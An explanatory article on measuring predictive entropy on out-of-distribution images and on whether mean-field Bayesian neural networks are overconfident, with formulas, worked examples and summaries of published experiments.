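# Predictive entropy on out-of-distribution images, and overconfidence in mean-field Bayesian networks

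## Bayesian image classifiers, the mean-field approximation and predictive entropy

An image classifier is a program, now usually a neural network, that takes the pixels of an image and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, has ten classes, including cat, ship and truck. A network trained on those photographs also returns ten probabilities for a picture of a house number, because the list has no entry for "none of these". An image from the same source as the training images is called in-distribution. The picture of a house number is out-of-distribution (OOD) because it comes from a different source, and like many OOD images, it shows none of the trained classes.

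A classifier should presumably spread its probability over the classes when given an out-of-distribution (OOD) image, and predictive entropy measures how spread out that probability is. Much of the research that uses this measure concerns Bayesian neural networks, which average the predictions of many settings of the network's weights (the adjustable numbers inside it) instead of using a single setting. Exact averaging is infeasible for networks of useful size. The most common approximation, called mean-field, treats each weight as independent of all the others. Researchers dispute whether this approximation leaves the averaged predictions too confident on OOD images.

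### Why a single network can be confident about anything

The last layer of a classifier produces one real number per class, the logit. The softmax function turns the $K$ logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The results are positive and sum to one. Only the differences between logits matter, so adding 10 to every logit changes no probability. Logits of 4, 0 and 0 give the leading class a probability of 0.96, and doubling them to 8, 0 and 0 gives it 0.999. A network's prediction is therefore uncertain only when its logits are nearly equal. Ordinary training favors high probability on the correct labels of the training images, and its objective doesn't cover any other kind of image.

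*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that scaling up almost any input makes a ReLU network arbitrarily confident, under a mild condition on the weights. The units of such a network compute $\max(0, t)$, the rectified linear unit or ReLU. The network divides the input space into finitely many convex pieces, and within each piece every logit is a linear function of the pixels. If all the pixel values of an input are multiplied by a growing factor $\alpha$, the input eventually stays in one piece. Each logit is then linear in $\alpha$, so the gap between the logit with the largest slope and the others grows without limit, and the softmax probability of its class tends to 1.

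The theorem does not quite apply to images, as Hein and colleagues point out, because pixel values lie between 0 and 1 and the growing input soon leaves that range, so the evidence for images is empirical. Their CIFAR-10 network, which misclassified 8.87 percent of the test photographs, gave its top class a mean probability of 0.949 on CIFAR-10 and 0.800 on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. A mean of 0.800 is high for images that show none of the ten classes. When they added noise images to the training, with a penalty on confident predictions for them, the SVHN mean fell to 0.327. The mean on CIFAR-100, which has photographs of other everyday objects, barely changed (0.764 before, 0.761 after), so low confidence on one kind of OOD image evidently need not carry over to another.

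Louizos and Welling (2017) give a smaller example in *Multiplicative Normalizing Flows for Variational Bayesian Neural Networks*, using MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They rotated a 3 in steps, and at 90 degrees an ordinary network put high probability on a wrong digit. A Bayesian network with a more elaborate approximation than mean-field was far less confident on the rotated digits.

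### Averaging over weights

Ordinary training ends with a single setting of the weights, $w$. Many other settings would fit the training images about as well but may give different predictions on other images. The Bayesian approach keeps all of these settings and counts each in proportion to its plausibility.

It begins with a prior $p(w)$, a distribution over the weights that the researcher chooses before seeing any data. A common choice is a Gaussian centred on zero for each weight. The likelihood $p(\mathcal{D} \mid w)$ is the probability that a network with weights $w$ gives to all the correct labels in the training data $\mathcal{D}$. Bayes' rule combines the two into the exact posterior:

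$$p(w \mid \mathcal{D}) = \frac{p(\mathcal{D} \mid w)\, p(w)}{p(\mathcal{D})}$$

The denominator, the evidence, is the average of the likelihood over the prior. For a new image $x$, the predictive distribution over the label $y$ is then the average of the softmax outputs under the posterior, and in practice an average over $M$ sampled settings stands in for it:

$$p(y \mid x, \mathcal{D}) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\, p(w \mid \mathcal{D})\, dw \;\approx\; \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} p(y \mid x, w_m)$$

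To use the formula, one draws $M$ weight settings $w_m$, runs the image through the network with each, and averages the resulting class probabilities. The sampled networks should mostly agree on a familiar image, because the training data constrain them there. On an unfamiliar image, they may assign high probability to different classes, which spreads out the average even if each network is confident. However, the formula doesn't guarantee that the sampled networks will differ on a given OOD image; whether they do depends on the model, the prior and the data.

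### The mean-field approximation

Neither the evidence nor the integral has a closed form for a neural network. Variational inference replaces the exact posterior with the nearest member of a simpler family of distributions. The mean-field Gaussian family gives every weight its own independent Gaussian:

$$q(w) = \prod_i \mathcal{N}(w_i \mid \mu_i, \sigma_i^2)$$

The mean-field Gaussian family is appealing because it needs few parameters. A network with 2.4 million weights needs 4.8 million numbers, a mean and a standard deviation for each weight, while a single Gaussian with correlations between all pairs of weights would need nearly three trillion. But if the data fix only the sum of two weights, so that one can rise as the other falls, the exact posterior forms a slanted ridge, which independent Gaussians cannot represent. They also have only one peak, while the exact posterior may have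 many. Louizos and Welling call the mean-field family the most common one for Bayesian neural networks, and a limiting one.

"Nearest" here means smallest Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from $q$ to the posterior:

$$\mathrm{KL}\left[q(w) \,\|\, p(w \mid \mathcal{D})\right] = \mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\log q(w) - \log p(w \mid \mathcal{D})\right]$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. It isn't symmetric. Because it averages over $q$, it heavily penalizes a $q$ that puts probability on weights that are very unlikely under the posterior, but only lightly penalizes one that gives little probability to plausible weights.

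As it stands, the formula contains the posterior, which nobody can compute. Substituting Bayes' rule gets round this:

$$\mathrm{KL}\left[q(w) \,\|\, p(w \mid \mathcal{D})\right] = \log p(\mathcal{D}) - \Big( \mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\log p(\mathcal{D} \mid w)\right] - \mathrm{KL}\left[q(w) \,\|\, p(w)\right] \Big)$$

The expression in the large brackets is the evidence lower bound, or ELBO. It never exceeds the log evidence, because the divergence on the left is never negative. Since the log evidence does not depend on $q$, raising the ELBO lowers the divergence by the same amount. The ELBO's two terms trade off fit to the training labels against closeness of $q$ to the prior. If a weight has little effect on the fit, the ELBO is therefore highest when that weight's Gaussian stays near the prior.

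A mean-field network is a Bayesian neural network with this family as its approximate posterior, fitted by maximising the ELBO. In *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019) give two conditions for success. The family must contain a good approximation to the posterior, and the fitting procedure must select it. They judge an approximation by its predictions, since for most tasks a distribution over weights matters only through the predictions it produces.

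### Bayes by Backprop

The best-known fitting procedure is Bayes by Backprop, which Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues (2015), in *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, introduced. It stores two numbers per weight, a mean $\mu$ and a number $\rho$ from which the standard deviation follows as $\sigma = \log(1 + e^{\rho})$, which is always positive. One round of training goes like this:

1. Draw a random number $\epsilon$ for each weight from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1.
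2. Set each weight to $w = \mu + \sigma \epsilon$.
3. Run training images through the network with these weights and compute $f = \log q(w) - \log p(w) - \log p(\mathcal{D} \mid w)$, an estimate of the negative ELBO from a single sample.
4. Compute the gradient $\partial f / \partial w$ by ordinary backpropagation. The gradient for $\mu$ is $\partial f / \partial w + \partial f / \partial \mu$, and the gradient for $\rho$ is $\frac{\partial f}{\partial w} \cdot \frac{\epsilon}{1 + e^{-\rho}} + \frac{\partial f}{\partial \rho}$.
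5. Move $\mu$ and $\rho$ a small step against their gradients, and start again with fresh random numbers.

The second step makes this work because all the randomness is in $\epsilon$, whose distribution does not depend on $\mu$ or $\rho$, so the gradient passes through the sampled weight to both parameters. In practice each round uses a small batch of images, and the prior term has to be divided among the batches. An equal split is the obvious choice, though Blundell and colleagues also had success putting most of the term on the early batches of each pass through the data.

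Blundell and colleagues tested Bayes by Backprop on MNIST, using two hidden layers of 1,200 units each. Ordinary training gave an error rate of 1.88 percent, and dropout, a standard remedy for overfitting, gave 1.36 percent. Bayes by Backprop gave 2.04 percent with a Gaussian prior and 1.32 percent with a prior that mixes a wide and a narrow Gaussian, so it was the worst or the best of the three methods depending on the prior. These error rates are for in-distribution digits and don't show how the network behaves on OOD images. The paper's direct evidence about inputs unlike the training data comes from a one-dimensional curve-fitting task, where the spread of the predictions widened in regions without data. The paper also mentions that variational methods tend to underestimate uncertainty. Blundell and colleagues had feared this would cause too little exploration in their decision-making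 experiments, but did not find that it did.

Three other methods are often compared with mean-field networks. MC dropout switches off a random selection of units at test time and averages the predictions over many selections. A deep ensemble averages the predictions of several networks, each trained from a different random start. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) builds a chain of weight settings that samples the exact posterior if it runs for long enough. Researchers use HMC as the reference for that posterior, although the computation it needs rises steeply with the size of the network.

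### Predictive entropy and its two parts

All of these methods end in a predictive distribution, a list of $K$ averaged class probabilities. Its Shannon entropy is the predictive entropy:

$$H = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \log p_k$$

Predictive entropy is measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms. It is 0 when one class has all the probability and $\log K$ when all $K$ classes are equally likely, which is 2.30 for ten classes. Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2024) write in *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty* that it has become the standard information-theoretic measure of predictive uncertainty.

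It has an obvious weakness. A scrawled digit that could be a 1 or a 7 should produce high entropy, and so should a photograph of a shoe, yet only the shoe is unfamiliar. Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, make this complaint and recommend a split that Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, had used to choose which examples were worth labelling. Write $\bar p$ for the averaged prediction and $p_m$ for the prediction of the sampled network $m$. Then

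$$\underbrace{H[\bar p]}_{\text{predictive entropy}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H[p_m]}_{\text{average entropy}} + \underbrace{I}_{\text{mutual information}}$$

The mutual information $I$ is the predictive entropy minus the average entropy of the individual networks' predictions. It measures how much the networks disagree. Formally, it is the information that the image's label would give about the weights. It also equals the average KL divergence from the individual predictions to the averaged one, so it can't be negative. The average entropy can't be negative either, so low predictive entropy guarantees low mutual information, as Smith and Gal note.

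The table illustrates the split with three sampled networks and three classes. A confident network assigns probability 0.98 to one class and 0.01 to each of the others, for an entropy of 0.11 nats.

| The three sampled networks | Averaged prediction | Predictive entropy | Average entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident, each in a different class | (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) | 1.10 | 0.11 | 0.99 |
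| Confident, all in the same class | (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0 |
| Uniform over the classes, all three | (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) | 1.10 | 1.10 | 0 |

When sampled networks confidently predict different classes, split evenly among three, their averaged prediction is the same as when every network assigns the classes equal probability. The predictive entropy is 1.10 nats in both cases, the maximum for three classes, so it cannot be used to tell them apart. The difference matters for a Bayesian network because the argument for averaging over weights was that plausible networks would disagree on unfamiliar images. If every sampled network assigns the classes equal probability, averaging adds nothing, because any one of them would have given the same prediction.

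Many papers interpret the average entropy as noise inherent in the data (aleatoric uncertainty) and the mutual information as ignorance of the right weights (epistemic uncertainty). Schweighofer and colleagues review criticism of that interpretation. For instance, the average entropy is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the noise under the true model, and it depends heavily on the posterior. The two terms still sum to the predictive entropy, however they are interpreted. In a mean-field network, both are computed from samples of $q$, so if $q$ is much too narrow, the mutual information may be close to zero on an image where samples from the exact posterior would give widely different predictions.

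### Calibration

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies of the labels. In the example of Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8 should include 80 correct ones. The usual summary is the expected calibration error. It sorts $n$ predictions into bins $B_1, \dots, B_S$ by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps in proportion to the size of the bins:

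$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{s=1}^{S} \frac{|B_s|}{n} \left| \mathrm{acc}(B_s) - \mathrm{conf}(B_s) \right|$$

If half the predictions have confidence 0.8 and are right 70 percent of the time, while the other half have confidence 0.95 and are right 95 percent of the time, the expected calibration error is 0.05. A classifier can have a low error without being useful. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) observe in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* that a model that ignores the image and always returns the overall class frequencies is perfectly calibrated. Calibration and its error are both defined using correct labels, and an image that shows none of the trained classes has no correct label on the list. For such images, Ovadia and colleagues report histograms of confidence and predictive entropy.

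## How the predictive entropy test is run

The test in its usual form goes back to the paper that introduced deep ensembles, *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* by Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016). Because a picture of a letter has no correct label among ten digits, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues settled for a weaker expectation, that predictions on letters should be closer to uniform than predictions on digits. They treated this as a separate quality from calibration. A run of the test has four steps:

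1. Train the classifier on the training images of one dataset, for example MNIST.
2. Run it on that dataset's own test images, then on a second dataset that has no class in common with it. The usual partner for MNIST is notMNIST, a set of images in the same format that show the letters A to J.
3. For each image, average the class probabilities over the $M$ sampled networks (weight samples, dropout masks or ensemble members) and compute the entropy of that average.
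4. Plot the entropies of the two sets of images as two histograms, on an axis that runs from 0 to $\log K$.

The order of operations in step 3 matters, because computing the entropies first and averaging afterwards would give the average entropy instead.

### Reading the histograms

Most test digits are easy to classify, so their entropies should cluster near zero. The letters' entropies should be much higher, ideally close to 2.30 nats. A peak near zero for the letters is a sign of overconfidence.

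With ten classes, a top-class probability of 0.9 corresponds to a predictive entropy between 0.33 nats, if one other class has all the remaining probability, and 0.54 nats, if the other nine share it equally. Below 0.05 nats, the top class has a probability above 0.99, so a peak in that range consists of letters that the averaged network labels as some digit with near certainty. Low predictive entropy guarantees low mutual information, so the sampled networks nearly all made the same confident choice, and averaging their predictions left the confidence high.

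Not every image in such a peak is a clear failure. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues looked at the letters on which their ensemble agreed most and found I and some versions of J, which look like a handwritten 1. It's reasonable for a digit classifier to label a vertical stroke as a 1, so it helps to look at the images in a peak before drawing conclusions from its height.

Reporting only the mean entropy would hide the peak. If half the letters have an entropy of 0 and the other half 2 nats, the mean is 1 nat, the same as if every letter had an entropy of 1 nat. In the first case, a user who trusts confident predictions would accept half the letters as digits.

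### The original experiments

For the MNIST experiment, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues used a network with three hidden layers of 200 ReLU units. They compared deep ensembles with MC dropout at a dropout rate of 0.1, and varied $M$, the number of ensemble members or dropout masks. Both methods gave low entropy on the test digits. On the notMNIST letters, entropy rose much faster with $M$ for deep ensembles than for MC dropout, whose entropy distribution kept a peak around zero.

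The expected value of the average entropy does not depend on $M$, so an increase in predictive entropy as $M$ grows must come from disagreement between the networks. The ensemble members evidently disagreed about many of the letters, while the dropout networks agreed about a good number of them. For a variant of the ensemble that also trained on adversarial examples (training images with a small change chosen to increase the loss), predictive entropy moved away from zero slightly faster still.

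The dropout rate probably contributed to the MC dropout result. Louizos and Welling point out that a random on-off mask has variance $\pi(1-\pi)$, where $1-\pi$ is the dropout rate. This variance is 0.25 at a rate of 0.5 but only 0.09 at 0.1, and less variance in the masks means less variance in the predictions. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues report that a rate of 0.5 performed worse, but they were comparing accuracy and related scores on the digits, and the rate that works best there may not give the most spread in predictions on letters.

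They repeated the test with a convolutional network trained on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, using CIFAR-10 photographs as the unfamiliar images. MC dropout was again overconfident, and the ensembles were less so. In the last experiment, they split ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, into dogs for training and all other categories as the unknown classes. They ran only ensembles here, and uncertainty on the unknown classes increased with ensemble size. This split removes style as an easy cue, because both halves are photographs from one collection and differ mainly in subject, whereas the letters and digits come from different collections and differ in style.

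The paper gives all of these entropy results as histograms, without a count of the letters in the MC dropout peak. An additional plot gets closer to a practical cost. It mixes MNIST test digits with notMNIST letters, keeps only the predictions whose top-class probability is at least some threshold $\tau$, and shows the accuracy on what remains:

$$\mathrm{accuracy}(\tau) = \frac{\text{correct predictions with } \max_k p_k \geq \tau}{\text{all predictions with } \max_k p_k \geq \tau}$$

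Every prediction on a letter counts as wrong, so a model can keep accuracy high only by giving the letters low confidence. Accuracy should rise with the confidence threshold $\tau$. For MC dropout, accuracy stayed low even at high thresholds, which means that it made wrong predictions on letters with high confidence. The deep ensembles did much better.

The curve shows how accurate the predictions are for somebody who acts on the confident ones and refers the rest to a person. Its height depends on the proportion of digits to letters in the test set. Suppose 950 of 1,000 digits pass the threshold $\tau = 0.9$, 940 of them classified correctly, and 200 of 1,000 letters also pass. Every letter counts as an error, so the accuracy is 940 out of 1,150, or 82 percent. With only 100 letters and the same share passing, it would be 97 percent. Two curves are comparable only if the proportions match.

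### Cumulative curves, mean maximum confidence and AUROC

Louizos and Welling ran the same test but replaced the histogram with the cumulative distribution, which they considered more informative. The height of the curve at an entropy $h$ is the share of images with entropy below $h$. If the curve for the letters is at 0.4 when the entropy is 0.5 nats, 40 percent of the letters have entropy below 0.5 nats. A peak near zero in the histogram becomes a steep rise at the left edge of the curve. For OOD images, a curve closer to the bottom right is better. The cumulative curve doesn't require a bin width, and curves for several methods fit on one plot without covering each other.

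Kristiadi, Däubener and Fischer (2019) explain in *Predictive Uncertainty Quantification with Compound Density Networks* that the preference reverses for in-distribution images, where a curve near the top left is better because the network should be confident about most of them. They plot curves for both kinds of image and print each method's test accuracy next to its name.

Researchers also summarize each method with a few numbers. Mean maximum confidence is the top-class probability averaged over a set of images, the figure that Hein and colleagues gave for CIFAR-10 and SVHN. With ten classes it can't fall below 0.1. AUROC is the probability that a random OOD image gets a higher uncertainty score than a random in-distribution image. It equals the share of all such pairs in which the OOD image scores higher, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. If three in-distribution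 digits have entropies of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 and two OOD letters have entropies of 0.5 and 1.5, the letter has the higher entropy in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83.

The results of Kristiadi and colleagues for MNIST and notMNIST, with a single hidden layer of 100 units, look like this:

| Method | Mean maximum confidence, digits | Mean maximum confidence, letters | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
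| Compound density network | 0.978 | 0.430 | 0.993 |
| Multiplicative normalizing flow | 0.959 | 0.504 | 0.977 |
| Variational matrix Gaussian | 0.938 | 0.507 | 0.964 |
| MC dropout | 0.950 | 0.665 | 0.928 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.970 | 0.740 | 0.862 |
| Noisy K-FAC | 0.949 | 0.744 | 0.848 |

The paper's own proposal, the compound density network, comes first. It uses an auxiliary network to produce a distribution over weights for each input. The normalizing flow is Louizos and Welling's approximation. The matrix Gaussian and noisy K-FAC are Bayesian networks that allow some correlation between weights. None of the six is a plain mean-field network.

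More surprisingly, MC dropout does better than the deep ensemble on the letters, which is the opposite of what Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found with the same two datasets and a deeper network. Louizos and Welling, using a convolutional network, also failed to reproduce the ensemble's advantage and suspected that the ensemble needed more tuning. A method's ranking on this test seems to depend at least as much on the architecture and training choices as on the method itself.

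Mean maximum confidence and AUROC can also give conflicting results. AUROC depends only on how the images rank by entropy. If a network gave every digit an entropy of 0.01 and every letter 0.02, its AUROC would be a perfect 1, even though it would be nearly certain about every letter. A network that returns equal probabilities for every image has the best possible mean maximum confidence on letters but an AUROC of 0.5. AUROC suits someone who wants to filter out unfamiliar images and can choose the threshold. It is not enough on its own to test whether a network is overconfident, because that depends on the probabilities themselves.

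### Too few samples lower the entropy

The averaged prediction in step 3 estimates the true predictive distribution from perhaps 5, 10 or 100 samples. With too few samples, the entropy comes out too low on average. The average of $M$ predictions varies from one draw to the next, and because entropy is concave, the expected entropy of this average is at most the entropy of the true average.

The three confident networks of the earlier example show how large the effect can be. Each puts 0.98 on a different class, and sampling produces the three types equally often, so the true predictive entropy is 1.10 nats. With one sample, the entropy is always 0.11. With two samples, both networks are of the same type one time in three, which gives 0.11 again. Otherwise, the average is (0.495, 0.495, 0.01), with an entropy of 0.74. The expected value is therefore 0.53, about half of the true figure. Continuing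 the calculation gives:

| Number of samples $M$ | Expected predictive entropy (nats) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 0.72 |
| 5 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 1.09 |
| Limit | 1.10 |

Using too few samples can create a false peak near zero entropy. With two samples, a third of such images have an entropy of 0.11 nats only because both networks happen to be of the same type. With five samples, this happens for about one image in 80.

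*Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) analyses the bias for posterior samples. The estimate of the average entropy is unbiased, so the whole shortfall lands on the mutual information, which can increase with the number of samples even though the underlying distribution stays the same. The leading term of the bias shrinks in proportion to $1/M$. A second-order expansion of the entropy around the true average $\bar p$ gives its size:

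$$\mathbb{E}\left[H_M\right] \approx H[\bar p] - \frac{1}{2M} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{\mathrm{Var}(p_k)}{\bar p_k}$$

Here $H_M$ is the entropy computed from $M$ samples, and $\mathrm{Var}(p_k)$ is the variance of the probability of class $k$ across sampled networks. The shortfall in the example is about $0.94/M$. If the sampled networks all give the same prediction, the variance and the bias are both zero, so a small $M$ does little harm on easy digits. It does more harm on images where the networks disagree, and these are the OOD images on which the test is supposed to reveal disagreement.

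In the extreme case, each network puts all its probability on one class, and averaging predictions amounts to counting labels. The variance is then $\bar p_k(1-\bar p_k)$, and the shortfall reduces to $(K-1)/(2M)$. This is the classical correction for an entropy estimated from $M$ labels, which *Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models* (2026) restates in a different setting. For ten classes, the shortfall is 0.45 nats with 10 samples and 0.045 with 100. The average of five such networks puts probability on at most five classes, so its entropy can't exceed $\log 5$, or 1.61 nats, however unfamiliar the image.

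Ensembles usually have five to ten members because each one requires a full training run. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2022) calls the resulting approximation "rather coarse". Whether the small number of members biases the test depends on what is being measured. If the test evaluates a five-member ensemble as a predictor, its prediction is the average of the five members' predictions, and the entropy of that average is exact. If the test measures how much the plausible networks disagree, comparing five ensemble members with 100 samples from a Bayesian network puts the ensemble at a disadvantage.

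A partial remedy is the jackknife, which *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* applies to the mutual information and which also works for predictive entropy. The method leaves out each sample in turn and computes the entropy of the average of the rest. If $H_{M-1}$ is the mean of these entropies, the corrected estimate is $M H_M - (M-1) H_{M-1}$. In the example, the correction raises the expected value from 0.53 to 0.95 with two samples, and from 0.72 to 1.08 with three. It is approximate and can fail when samples are few or predictions are nearly certain. It can also overshoot on a single image. Two networks that disagree get a corrected entropy of 1.37, above the maximum of 1.10 for three classes. The correction is safer for averages over many images than for the histogram.

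### What a report of the test has to state

A histogram of entropies is hard to interpret, and harder to compare with another paper's, without the following details:

- The number of samples $M$ for every method in the comparison, for the reasons just given.
- The pair of datasets, and any other images that went into the training. Charpentier, Borchert and colleagues (2021), in *Natural Posterior Network*, tested a CIFAR-10 classifier whose training had included SVHN images. Its entropy scored 99.9 out of 100 at separating SVHN from CIFAR-10, but 68 on CelebA, a set of photographs of faces. (The score is the area under the precision-recall curve, a relative of AUROC.) The choice of pair also decides what the right answer is. Kristiadi and colleagues ran a harder test with pictures of clothing turned upside down, where the differences between methods were smaller. But an upside-down shirt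 is still a shirt, so uniform probabilities are not obviously the correct response.
- The preprocessing of both datasets. In the experiments of Charpentier and colleagues, the entropy of a CIFAR-10 ensemble scored 85 on SVHN but only 25 on images whose pixel values had not been scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The MNIST ensemble fell from 98 or 99 on ordinary OOD datasets to 41. This fits the theorem of Hein and colleagues, because unscaled pixels take the input far outside the usual range.
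- The accuracy on the in-distribution test images. An untrained network with nearly equal logits gives close to maximal entropy on letters, and on digits too. Kristiadi and colleagues had a milder case, a network that was very uncertain about the letters but also less accurate and less confident than the others on the digits.
- The logarithm. The maximum for ten classes is 2.30 in nats and 3.32 in bits, so an entropy of 1.5 is 65 percent of the maximum in one unit and 45 percent in the other. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Deep Learning Approaches to Radio Galaxy Classification* (2022) is a good model here: it specifies natural logarithms and nats, and gives the maximum for its two classes as about 0.693.

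### Recent uses

The protocol has changed little in a decade. In *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025) used variational inference to train a Bayesian network with two hidden layers of ten units on MNIST. Their approximate posterior was a Gaussian that allows limited correlation between weights, so it wasn't mean-field. They plotted the density of predictive entropy for MNIST digits and notMNIST letters, citing Lakshminarayanan and colleagues for the procedure. On unaltered images, entropy was low for the digits and higher for the letters.

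Arce and colleagues then mixed digits and letters in equal numbers, kept a given share of the images, starting with those with the lowest entropy, and measured accuracy on that share. The resulting curve is similar to the accuracy-against-confidence curve, but its horizontal axis shows the share of images kept instead of a threshold. If every digit had lower entropy than every letter, accuracy would be high until half the images were kept, then fall to at most 50 percent when all of them were kept. Their network achieved high accuracy on the low-entropy images because most of them were digits.

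*Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) compares the entropy distribution on MNIST with those on Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and Kuzushiji-MNIST (Japanese characters), and also computes the ratio of OOD to in-distribution entropy. Outside the standard benchmarks, *Galaxy Morphology Classification* (2026) uses predictive entropy as its baseline score for detecting images unfamiliar to a galaxy classifier.

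## The view that independent weights cause overconfidence away from the data

When a mean-field network labels letters as digits with near certainty, its overconfidence may come from the prior, the architecture or the approximate posterior. According to the oldest explanation, it comes from the approximate posterior, because independent Gaussians fitted by variational inference are too narrow, especially in the directions that matter for unfamiliar inputs. On this view, networks sampled from the approximation make similar predictions for a letter, while networks sampled from the exact posterior would make different ones.

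According to Foong and colleagues, David MacKay noted in 1992 that a Gaussian approximation needed its full covariance matrix for predictions to become more uncertain away from the data, though he gave no detailed explanation. The view is still current. *Confidence-Uncertainty Boundary Calibration for Bayesian Deep Learning in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) attributes the overconfidence of variational networks on out-of-distribution inputs to the approximation, which contracts the posterior, rather than to Bayesian inference itself.

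### Why the fitted Gaussian is too narrow

The KL divergence from $q$ to the posterior is large if $q$ often produces weights that have almost no posterior probability, but plausible weights that $q$ misses add little to it. If the data determine only the sum of two weights, the posterior forms a diagonal ridge. A Gaussian with independent weights can stretch only along the axes, so if it were as long as the ridge, most of its samples would fall outside it. Minimizing the divergence therefore shrinks $q$ to roughly the width of the ridge, which leaves both ends uncovered.

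For a Gaussian posterior, the amount of shrinkage has an exact formula. Let the posterior over $n$ weights have mean $m$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, and call the inverse $\Lambda = \Sigma^{-1}$ the precision matrix. The approximation $q$ has means $\mu_i$ and variances $\sigma_i^2$. The divergence between the two Gaussians is

$$\mathrm{KL}[q \,\|\, p] = \frac{1}{2}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{n} \Lambda_{ii}\sigma_i^2 - \sum_{i=1}^{n}\log \sigma_i^2 + (\mu - m)^\top \Lambda\, (\mu - m) + \log\det\Sigma - n\right]$$

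Only the diagonal entries of $\Lambda$ appear in the first sum, because $q$ has no covariances for the other entries to multiply. The third term is smallest, at zero, when $\mu = m$, so the mean-field approximation gets the mean right. *Frequentist Consistency of Variational Bayes* (2017) finds the variances by setting the derivative with respect to each $\sigma_i^2$ to zero:

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\Lambda_{ii} - \frac{1}{\sigma_i^2}\right) = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \sigma_i^2 = \frac{1}{\Lambda_{ii}}$$

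The mean-field variance of a weight is one over the matching diagonal entry of the posterior precision matrix. For a Gaussian, this is also the weight's variance when all the other weights are known exactly. The true variance $\Sigma_{ii}$ includes the uncertainty about the other weights, so it is at least as large.

Margossian and Saul (2023), in *The Shrinkage-Delinkage Trade-off*, prove that when the posterior is Gaussian, the mean-field variance of a weight never exceeds its true variance, and is strictly smaller for at least one weight if the posterior has any correlations. They also analyse a case where every pair of weights has the same positive correlation $\varepsilon$. As the number of weights grows, each mean-field variance tends to $1-\varepsilon$ times the true one, or a tenth of it when the correlation is 0.9. In the same limit, the KL divergence per weight goes to zero, so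 a fit can score very well on the quantity that training minimises even when its variances are ten times too small.

The posterior of a neural network is not Gaussian. In Margossian and Saul's experiments with non-Gaussian posteriors from the statistics literature, mean-field variances were too small on average, though not for every variable.

### A two-weight example

A model with two weights is enough to show how narrow variances affect predictions. Let the output be $f = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$, let all the training inputs lie along the direction $(1,1)$, and let the exact posterior have

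$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.9 \\ -0.9 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{1}{0.19}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.9 \\ 0.9 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Linear regression produces this posterior when each weight has an independent Gaussian prior with variance 1.9. Inputs along $(1,1)$ provide information only about the sum of the weights, so the posterior is narrow for the sum and as wide as the prior for the difference. *Technical Report for Biases in Variational Learning* uses a Gaussian with the same two axes to illustrate what it calls compactness.

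The formula gives each weight a mean-field variance of $1/\Lambda_{ii} = 0.19$. The two-variable expression in *LR-GLM* (2019) gives the same number. For variances $a$ and $c$ and covariance $b$, the first weight's mean-field variance is $a - b^2/c$, which here is $1 - 0.81 = 0.19$.

The predictive variance at an input $x$ is $x^\top \Sigma x$ under the exact posterior and $0.19\,(x_1^2 + x_2^2)$ under the mean-field approximation. For inputs of length 1:

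| Distribution over the weights | Predictive variance along the data, (1,1)/√2 | Predictive variance across the data, (1,−1)/√2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Exact posterior | 0.1 | 1.9 |
| Mean-field approximation | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Independent weights with the true variances | 1 | 1 |

In the direction perpendicular to the data, the mean-field variance is a tenth of the prior's. This reduction comes from fitting a round Gaussian inside a slanted, ridge-shaped posterior, not from the data, since no training input had any component in that direction. Along the data, the mean-field variance is somewhat too high, and the opposing view starts from this fact.

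In the last row of the table, $q$ keeps the true variance of each weight and ignores only the correlation. *Good Initializations of Variational Bayes for Deep Models* (2018) states that this is the result of minimising the KL divergence in the other direction, from the posterior to $q$. The predictive variance is then ten times too high along the data and about half of what it should be across them. Reversing the divergence therefore changes the error but does not remove it, since no pair of independent Gaussians can give a variance of 0.1 in one diagonal direction and 1.9 in the other. Variational inference favours the narrow version, whose divergence from the posterior is 0.83 nats. The divergence is 3.43 nats for the version with the true variances, in which $w_1 + w_2$ has a variance of 2 instead of the posterior's 0.2.

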